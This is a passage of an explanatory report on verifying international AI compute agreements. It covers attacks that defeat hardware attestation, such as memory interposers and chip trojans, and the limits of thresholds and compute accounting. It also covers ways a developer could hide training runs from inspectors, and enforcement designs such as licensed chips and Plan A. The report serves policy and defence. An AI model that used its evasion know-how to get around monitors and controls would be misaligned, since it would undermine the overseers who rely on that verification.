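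The equipment has since become cheaper. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack that needs one brief visit to install a device whose parts cost $159, excluding labour. The rest can be done in software. On Intel's system, the researchers got a backdoored virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. The effect on AMD's system was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

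Parts for all 12,500 servers would cost about $2 million, less than 0.1% of the data centre's cost. An inspector who opened a server might find the device, but a company that had copied a key could remove its equipment before the inspection. Neither attack would help a company pass a re-run or a cryptographic proof of its declared work, because those checks don't rely on keys in its machines.

### Attacks the makers never promised to stop

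On the day of the disclosure, Intel repeated in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan to provide mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

The weakness will last as long as the hardware, because Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption in its current processors through microcode, the low-level code that a maker can update after sale, according to Chuang and colleagues. By contrast, AMD could issue firmware updates against Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Fabricked let a malicious host forge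 AMD's attestation reports without physical access, but a Verifier can refuse machines that lack the update.

The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the makers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand exactly this kind of physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, argues instead that the attacks confirm the makers were right to exclude physical access from the threats they protect against. It explains that a customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to tamper with the machines.

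That could be a sensible arrangement for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect. It doesn't work when the company under inspection owns the building and employs the guards. That case matters most for AI verification, and the makers' disclaimers exclude it, so a regulator who treats today's attestation reports as proof against the owner is assuming a guarantee the makers don't offer.

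Sakurai proposes to reduce the danger by proving which organisation manages a machine. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity, and anyone checking an attestation report also checks that certificate, which takes about five milliseconds. An attacker could then no longer pass off a server in a private workshop as one in a guarded data centre. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one mainly for cloud providers.

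Sakurai does not consider attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so a company's certificate for its own servers would give little assurance to a regulator who suspects that company. The scheme would be more useful if an inspectorate issued the certificates after examining and sealing the machines. An independent cloud provider could also issue them for an AI company that rents its servers.

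### Better encryption and sealed boxes

TEE.fail exploits a design choice in how processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell when data repeats. Intel's older protection for personal computers avoided this, but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the newer design as a step back that Intel took to support a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies a wider trend towards protections that slow the machine very little but give up resistance to physical attacks.

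The trade-off may not have to be so severe. In *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) propose storing a random number or counter with the data so that the encrypted result varies. They would put these values in the part of memory that normally holds error-correction codes, so the processor doesn't have to fetch them separately. They estimate an overall slowdown of about 2%, including further protections against altered data.

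This addresses attacks that observe memory. To stop DDRop, the processor would also have to verify that the data it reads is current. A counter stored beside the data wouldn't be enough, because it could be just as out of date. Both remedies need new processors, and Sakurai considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026.

The sealed FlexHEG enclosure is meant to keep the owner away from the memory modules altogether. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Smartcards and payment terminals show that makers can protect small devices from the people holding them, but Ansari notes that the protection takes extra circuitry, power and design work.

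Petrie's embedded off-switch depends less on an enclosure because its security blocks are inside the accelerator, where the attacks on server memory would not reach them. But Ansari points out that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no single hardened boundary around them.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners do with their chips. In February 2021, it announced a graphics card that would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It did this because cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. It later extended the limit to other models. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent owners from removing the limit.

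Within weeks, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally lifted the limit on the first model. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the restricted cards. Neither required owners to open their cards.

The limiter shows that a chip maker will restrict a particular workload when this suits its business, and that customers will still buy the product. But it is a discouraging precedent for security. The restriction lasted about 15 months against people trying to make a modest profit, and it only had to recognise one well-known type of calculation, while AI training is much more varied.

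Its failure was also particularly damaging because anyone could download the program that unlocked the cards. An attack that someone must repeat on every machine is much less of a threat to a rule about large clusters. Designers of on-chip rules therefore have at least as much reason to worry about a firmware bug as about a laboratory that can open one chip.

### Circuits that only the maker knows about

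A chip could be completely secure against its owner and still be unacceptable to a rival state. If a Chinese data centre used American accelerators with built-in rules, its operator would worry about hidden ways to copy its weights or shut it down. China's internet regulator had similar worries when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. If the data centre used Chinese accelerators instead, an American inspector would worry that the chips reported less computation than they performed.

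A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, often one that stays inactive until a particular signal triggers it. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places this risk mainly in design and manufacture, so guarding the finished chip doesn't remove it. The change can be as subtle as altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, a method described in a paper that Schneier discussed in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018).

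That paper also noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues from other cases of supply-chain betrayal that undetected malicious hardware is probably in use today. That suspicion is reasonable, and two rivals negotiating a treaty can distrust each other's chips even without a confirmed case.

Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send a layout to a manufacturer such as TSMC and get back finished chips, which may contain billions of transistors. To check that a chip matches the layout, an inspector typically grinds or etches it away and photographs it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a maker had swapped 1% of a shipment of 100,000 accelerators for altered ones, destroying 300 at random would give a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. At an assumed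 price of $30,000 each, the sample would cost $9 million. If only ten chips in the shipment were altered, the same sample would have about a 3% chance of including one.

If every chip contains the trojan, any sample will include it, but the inspector still has to recognise it. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied published microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Designers assemble such chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. All four libraries contained cells that performed different functions but looked the same in the images. Most of these pairs had opposite outputs. For example, one cell might output a 1 when its two inputs differ, and the other when they match.

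They used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core, that would give a program privileges it should not have. An inspector working with images like those in the study would not have seen it. OpenTitan, an open security design that a guarantee processor could build on, also uses Ibex.

Lookalike cells were more common at smaller feature sizes, with a marked increase at 28 nanometres. Manufacturers make leading accelerators on much finer processes, where the problem could well be worse, though the study did not test this. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. Dorschel and colleagues did not consider whether electrical tests would expose the swap. They also assumed that the attacker could only exchange cells from the same library, whereas a fully malicious factory could do far more.

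Designers can avoid the lookalike cells, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that doing so would have very little effect on a chip's size or speed. But this prevents only one kind of attack. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews threats from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. The attacks it identifies include malicious circuits in components licensed from other firms, changes to the silicon's chemical treatment, and the substitution of a different chip during packaging. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can patch any of these once the chips are in use.

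A chip's maker has a lot of power over attestation even if the chip has no trojan. The Ritual engineer's post suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they sell, and that a government could compel them to hand over the keys for particular machines. The engineer calls this speculative. A Chinese Verifier would still find it hard to accept an American company's signature as proof of what another American company was running.

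### Sharing a chip, or avoiding the need to

Ilhan and colleagues propose concentrating the most demanding checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral verification bodies could examine these chips, using data-sharing methods that protect manufacturers' trade secrets. For AI verification, this would favour putting the guarantee in a small separate chip instead of the accelerator. This chip would not need to be especially fast, so rivals could make it on an older process with larger features, where lookalike cells are rarer and images are clearer.

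Open designs would help for the same reason. Both sides could read the plans of a guarantee processor, agree on which cells to avoid, and each inspect chips taken at random from the same batch. They would still need evidence that the factory had followed the plans. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) identifies weakness against physical attack and dependence on the manufacturer for attestation as serious limitations of current TEEs. Flashbots argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach, but its evidence is mainly research on separate parts of the problem.

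Doing this for a leading accelerator looks much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says both sides would need confidence in every firm along the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, and that it is unclear what would provide it. Open processors exist but are far slower than the best AI hardware. The paper estimates that the work could take years of collaboration, but says several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips. It raises these doubts about a shared facility for re-running work, so they apply to the minimal approach too.

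Cankaya and colleagues' gateway avoids the need for a shared processor, as does the proposal for each side to bring its own computers to the shared facility. At that facility, a trojan in an American machine could get a false result accepted only if the Chinese machine beside it produced the same one. The two sides would still have to stop either machine from leaking the company's secrets, because matching results don't rule out a leak.

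This seems to be the most convincing answer to distrust between rivals, since it works even if neither side learns whether the other's chips contain a trojan. However, someone has to monitor the building.

### Companies, smugglers and states

Ansari argues that designers should ask who is attacking a chip, rather than treat "tamper-proof" as a property it either has or lacks. Ansari's three classes of adversary are commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. In practice, the important differences between them are whether they can visit the machines and how many they need to break.

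A company in the regulator's own country has staff who might report it, assets that a court can seize and a known address. Ansari expects such firms to attack mainly through firmware and software, where secure boot and prompt updates are a good defence. That expectation seems a little optimistic, because TEE.fail and DDRop are cheap enough that price alone no longer keeps a firm from attacking the hardware. But a regulator can send inspectors, so tamper-evident hardware would probably be enough.

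Current servers don't meet even that standard, since someone can open one, copy a key and close it again. Seals and cameras would be a fairly cheap improvement, but repairs would also break seals. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for GPUs, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day. Inspectors would need to be on site, or at least watch each repair by video, to know which seals were broken only for repairs.

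Evidence of tampering is no use against smugglers, because the regulator can't inspect a chip it can't find. The chip itself has to resist tampering, but only enough to make unlocking it unprofitable. Smugglers will pay $1,000 for the labour to unlock a $30,000 chip, but they have no reason to do it if it takes a specialist laboratory and $50,000. Petrie's off-switch aims to provide this kind of protection, which makes smuggling the strongest case for building enforcement into the chip. No current accelerator offers such protection. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features do not protect the operation of the chip itself from physical attack.

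A state can afford the laboratory needed to edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or probe them for secrets, although Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is the greater danger because it would reach a whole production run at once. A state that makes its own accelerators could add one without breaking any seal.

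For agreements between states, Ansari recommends the standard used in nuclear safeguards, that an attack should leave evidence inspectors can find later. This seems right for machines at declared sites, but it depends on frequent visits. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, so a monthly inspection might find the broken seals only after a training run was complete. Seals also don't protect against a chip that was already compromised when it arrived. Rivals would be safer relying on devices that each side can check for itself, and treating the accelerator's own reports as supporting evidence.

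## What each layer can and cannot see

Even a device that both sides trust can report only what it can measure. An accelerator can count operations and bytes, a landmark server can time a reply, and a power meter can record current, but none of these readings shows what the work is for.

### Facts without meaning

According to *Resourced Authority*, "attestation delivers facts, not semantics". Attestation can show whether an AI agent stayed in a closed-off environment and used only approved tools, but a finding of harm has to come from an audit or something like a court. Under the paper's scheme, others could challenge such a finding within a set period and appeal to a slower, more trusted process.

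The scheme works best when the outcome is easy to observe. Everyone can find out whether an AI agent managing an electricity grid kept the power on, but members of an online community may disagree for months about whether an AI moderator's decisions did any damage. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm because a finding afterwards would come too late.

Rules on the pace of AI development also depend on judgements about purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Someone has to decide which computing jobs count toward the limit, and a company could describe the same experiment as safety research or as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundaries are fuzzy, but they would rather count a harmless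 job than miss one that speeds up progress.

The simplest rule would count all of an AI company's computing toward the limit. A regulator could check this from chip-hours alone, but companies would have to do safety research and serve models to the public within that limit.

People with access to a company's internal evidence can still be unsure what it means. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

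### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Hardware can't measure how dangerous a model is, so regulators set limits on something it might be able to measure. They usually choose training compute because, with a given method, more compute generally produces a more capable model. But methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

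C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and the average value of k was 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The compute it requires will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

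The estimate is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues had only three families of Meta's Llama models from which to estimate k. Their range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50. If the true figure is 1, methods are not improving and the threshold never goes out of date. If it is 50, the capability in the example will fall below the EU's threshold in about seven months.

Recent disclosures suggest that a training-compute threshold can already miss frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of these models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on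 this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows exceptions, and these may be the models that matter most. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. Nesov suggests that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, an equally capable model might need only about 10²⁶ with this year's better methods. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a threshold could cover the strongest model today and soon fail to cover an equally capable one.

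OpenAI's proposed alternative, pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, has a similar weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. o3, which had more reinforcement learning, had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

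Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But developers split text into tokens differently and use different training data, so their figures are hard to compare. A Verifier also can't read the loss from a chip's counters, because measuring it requires someone to run the model on an agreed text.

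### Lowering the threshold

Defenders of compute limits reply that regulators can revise them. The EU's AI Act allows this, although Ansari notes that it gives no formula. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year.

When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

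Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold instead, to 10²⁶. The compute used for leading models had been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. A regulator with few staff may want to concentrate on the largest models, but after Anthropic's disclosure it would be risky to assume that only those are dangerous.

Lower thresholds also give the Verifier many more machines to watch. At 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H100s need nearly five months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. In the example, the equivalent two years later is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 1,000 H100s about 80 days at the same speed. Far more companies can assemble 1,000 accelerators than 20,000.

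The defenders' other reply is that compute still matters a great deal. McCandlish also stressed that it remains an important foundation for AI research and development, IT之家 reported. Anthropic's spending supports this. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this presumably paid for serving customers and running experiments. Because developers also need compute to discover better methods, a limit on a company's total computing power might hold up better than a limit on each training run.

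Some improvements also help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A small secret project that copied the method would gain much less from it than a leading company would. Ho and colleagues' formula leaves this out because they had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale.

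A smaller training run doesn't prove that developers have stopped needing more compute. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to a chip shortage and partly to more efficient ways of improving performance. It expected pretraining compute to start growing again.

Compute limits therefore seem more useful for choosing which companies to examine than for deciding which models are safe. Kaplan would combine several other measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. All of these require access to the model or the people who work on it.

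### One model under two names

A compute limit can treat two equally capable models differently, and a check on the weights can fail to distinguish two services when one is much riskier. For example, in November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

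Suppose someone asks for a program that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software. Fable's safeguards should block the request, but Mythos might help an approved security firm that is testing the hospital's defences. A cryptographic proof of which weights ran, like the one FlashProve aims to provide, would not distinguish the two services. If Anthropic mistakenly gave a criminal access to Mythos, the proof for the answer would still be valid. Counting training operations would not help either, because there was only one training run.

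Attestation could distinguish the services if the signed report covered the filters and settings as well as the weights. The Verifier would then know which filter was in place, but would need to test whether it worked. The Verifier would have to check the deployer's account records to find out whether the customer was really a security firm.

Some rules, such as those on protecting weights, should treat the two as one model, because someone who stole the weights would have the same model whichever name Anthropic sold it under. A rule on who may use dangerous capabilities has to cover the filters and the customers too.

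### Accounting for every chip-hour

Neither a threshold nor a proof about a declared model rules out other work on the same machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a way to limit that work, called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and lets a Verifier check the entries, for instance by re-running some of the jobs. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

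A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company can account for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 are unexplained. The Verifier should assume that the chips could have run at top speed during those hours, which would allow about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work, or about a ninth of the EU's threshold. But the company could save the weights each month and continue the next, and in a year the hidden work would add up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten such sites could together reach 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

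The Verifier therefore has to add up the gaps over time and across sites. The acceptable gap also shrinks each year, because improved methods can produce a more capable model from the same unexplained hours.

A company could also hide work inside the hours it declares. If a job takes 60 chip-hours and the company reports 100, re-running the job will still produce the right answer, and the other 40 hours will look accounted for. Power readings may not expose this, since the chips are busy throughout. To catch it, the Verifier needs to know how efficiently the job should have run. Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open problem, along with predicting how much power a given job should use.

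Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain in April and found that none of the three had an independent technical way to confirm a developer's compute figures or to establish that the developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Machines outside the accounts

Compute accounting covers only the machines the Verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, mainly because few firms make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace, and the older ones lack newer features for proving their identity or location.

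A regulator also has to decide which chips to track. Current export controls distinguish AI chips from other processors, and a treaty could do the same. Processors outside the definition would then go uncounted, even if someone later found a way to train models on them.

Searching for data centres can still help. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared one, and that electricity records can reveal a large cluster. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw very roughly 7 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory.

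Sites of that size matter because a developer could link several of them. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to train in a few large data centres if no agreement forbids it, but a state secretly breaking an agreement would have good reason to spread the work out. At 40% of top speed, one site with 5,000 H100s would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while 20 sites would take about a month if linking them did not slow the work. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a single site could match the result of that training in 16 days.

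One remedy is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a model's answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes 17 bits. The group then needs to send about 4.4 megabits per second. At that speed, a full exchange of values for a model with 100 billion weights, about 200 gigabytes, would take more than four days, and a training run with 10,000 such exchanges would take over a century.

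But if compression and less frequent exchanges reduced the traffic a thousandfold, the same run would spend only about six weeks on transfers. Scher and Thiergart therefore count advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. The limit also needs physical monitoring, because someone could add a faster cable.

How much these gaps matter depends on how much computing power lies outside large, visible sites. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that their owners could declare. Kokotajlo's team uses this claim to support Plan A, its proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The summary includes no calculation. Testing the figure would require chip makers' sales records and a physical count at the declared sites. Even if the figure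 is correct, owners might not declare every data centre they could.

The remaining 1% could still be a lot of machines. If the world's AI chips had the combined power of 20 million H100s, 1% would equal 200,000 H100s. If someone brought those together, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China would be more than 2% of that stock, although many may be in large data centres that China could declare under a treaty.

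Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is persuasive if the aim is to keep a secret project from taking the lead, because the open projects would have about 99 times as much computing power. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of capability.

Plan A would also make research public, so a covert project could use everyone else's methods. backslashN worries that this would be safe only if inspectors watched every cluster large enough to exploit those methods, and that, given Anthropic's disclosure, smaller clusters than expected are large enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, for which nobody has a reliable figure.

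### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues want to combine six independent layers of checking. Their proposal covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It is meant to establish which models, data and code a company used. People still have to test the model and decide whether the agreed technical rule reduces the danger.

| Layer | What it can detect | What it misses | What could cover the gap |
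|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The software and work on that chip, in the most detail | Work on older chips without the features; false reports after someone steals a key or hides a backdoor | Taps and sensors that both sides can inspect |
| Network taps, including FlexHEG devices beside the chip | Data passing between accelerators, and whether it fits the declared work | Work that sends little data; traffic on links without a tap | Power readings and a search for extra cables |
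| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How busy the machines are, for comparison with the declared work | The purpose of the work; hidden jobs inside padded declarations | Re-runs and estimates of how long each job should take |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false records that staff know about | Projects run by a few loyal people | Intelligence work and technical checks |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts, or between an account and the records | Well-prepared lies; people whom inspectors don't know to interview | Whistleblowers and protected logs |
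| National intelligence | Hidden sites, unusual purchases and private communications | Well-concealed projects; findings that a state can't show to others without exposing its sources | Inspections that follow up a lead |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They expect people to find ways around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers have solved a long list of problems, so the technical layers seem a long way from complete. None of these three layers can report on a machine that nobody has fitted with the necessary equipment. The search for hidden sites therefore depends heavily on people and intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images and public information.

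Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology. But both rely on the same staff, so they are less independent than they seem. A company that hires only loyal people for a secret project weakens both layers.

Someone is also more likely to report a violation when more people know about it. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 people and 18% with ten. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret training run may need fewer people, which would make a report less likely.

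## Is evidence enough, or must the infrastructure be able to stop a computation?

Suppose inspectors learn during a training run that a company's model exceeds an agreed limit. A network tap or a power meter can't end the run, so someone has to persuade or force the company to stop. Cankaya's near-term system leaves this step to people. It needs no chips that both sides trust, partly because it doesn't have to control the accelerators. A system that can stop a computation does have to control them, which brings back the problems of tampering and distrust between rivals.

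### Twenty-nine days

Take a site with 100,000 accelerators that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 40% of an H100's top speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, so they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A company that knows the inspection dates would start just after the inspectors leave.

| Time between checks | Computation before the next check | Time left before the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP |
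|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 days |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 days |
| 30 days | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None; the run ended a day earlier |
| 91 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None; the run ended two months earlier |

Weekly checks would leave about three weeks of a 29-day run for inspectors to re-run samples and hear the company's explanation, and for the government to decide and act. With quarterly checks, the company could finish three such runs before anyone looked. Surprise visits help, but one visit on a random day each quarter would have only about a 32% chance of falling during a given run.

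In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same objection to monthly audits, because staff would know they had a month before the auditors came back. He proposes that research data centres publish logs of their work as it happens, for rival companies and governments to read. They would not have to wait for the next inspection, but somebody would still have to understand the logs and decide what to do.

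The time available is also likely to shrink. The central estimate in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that methods improve sixfold a year. If that continues, the same site could match the result of this run in about five days next year and in 19 hours the year after, so weekly checks would be too slow. Regulators could regain some time by setting the limit well below the level they fear. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the site would break the rule within three days, about 26 days before it reached 10²⁶.

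Acting after the run has finished still has some value, because a model needs accelerators to serve many users and a government could shut down the site. But an employee could carry the finished weights out on a few drives, and stopping the original machines would not prevent anyone from using those copies.

### When someone can act on the evidence

A company in the regulator's own country is the easiest case. A court can order it to stop, its cloud provider can cut it off, and the police can enter the building. Three weeks is probably enough for any of these. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site beside the staff, with the power to question them and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide, and leaves enforcement to governments.

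Evidence can also deter violations. If a company expects to gain $1 billion by breaking a rule and has a 95% chance of being caught, a fine of about $1.05 billion removes the expected profit. If the chance is 10%, the fine has to be $10 billion. But no fine is large enough to deter a company that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive and permanent lead.

False alarms also do less harm when the infrastructure only provides evidence. A false alarm from a power meter has to be explained, but one in a system that stops computations automatically idles the data centre. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, each day of downtime would cost the site in the example $4.8 million, not counting its customers' losses.

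Evidence can be useful between states even without a cap on anyone's models. In August 2026, an article in War on the Rocks considered an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Each side would still be free to develop AI, but would have less reason to fear a surprise. According to the article, warning is a weaker bargain than a cap, and is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent, since a country that did would prefer secrecy. Even this agreement would ban undeclared runs above the threshold, so the parties would have to settle in advance what would follow a serious breach.

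States can also enforce a limit from outside the infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. Sabotage requires evidence of the project, but no mechanism in the chip to stop the computation. However, the targeted state might treat it as an attack.

### When nobody does

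Evidence without enforcement clearly failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Governments had 13 years to respond, compared with three weeks in the example above.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that chips which run only with a licence would make safety standards easier to enforce, and that countries would then be more willing to cooperate because each could be more confident that the others were complying. That seems right if the mechanism works, because a government that knows its rival can't finish a forbidden run has less reason to begin one itself. But the paper says the chips may need to resist tampering by states, which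 no current accelerator does.

The main proposals differ a good deal in what would happen after a breach.

| Design | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps and re-runs | The Verifier reports the breach, and the run continues until someone acts | A court or government |
| Chip Security Act | The exporter reports a diverted chip, which keeps running | American officials and prosecutors |
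| Foster's planned bill | The chip won't run without a valid licence | Whoever issues the licences |
| FlexHEG rules | The guarantee processor blocks the forbidden work | The parties that approved the rules beforehand |
| Plan A | The chips stop | Either the United States or China |

A licence stops a run only when the licence expires. If licences last a month, a company can renew its licence, start the 29-day run the same day and finish in time. With weekly licences, the authoriser could end the run within seven days by refusing to renew the licence, provided it had learned of the run before the next renewal. A licence therefore replaces the court order, but the authoriser still needs the evidence.

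A FlexHEG's guarantee processor would block a prohibited computation directly, without waiting for a report. But it can block only what its rules describe. If the rule is a limit on operations, the processor will allow a dangerous model that took fewer operations than the limit.

### Plan A

The most ambitious use of a halt function is in Plan A, which Kokotajlo's team published in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours, the team puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

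Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's machines. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team estimates the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

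New American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could therefore stop the other's new chips by withholding the messages. Because people may suspect a way around this mechanism, Kokotajlo also suggests a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in a country such as Canada. The rival could seize them there with less risk of a world war than if it had to fire missiles at, for example, Northern Virginia.

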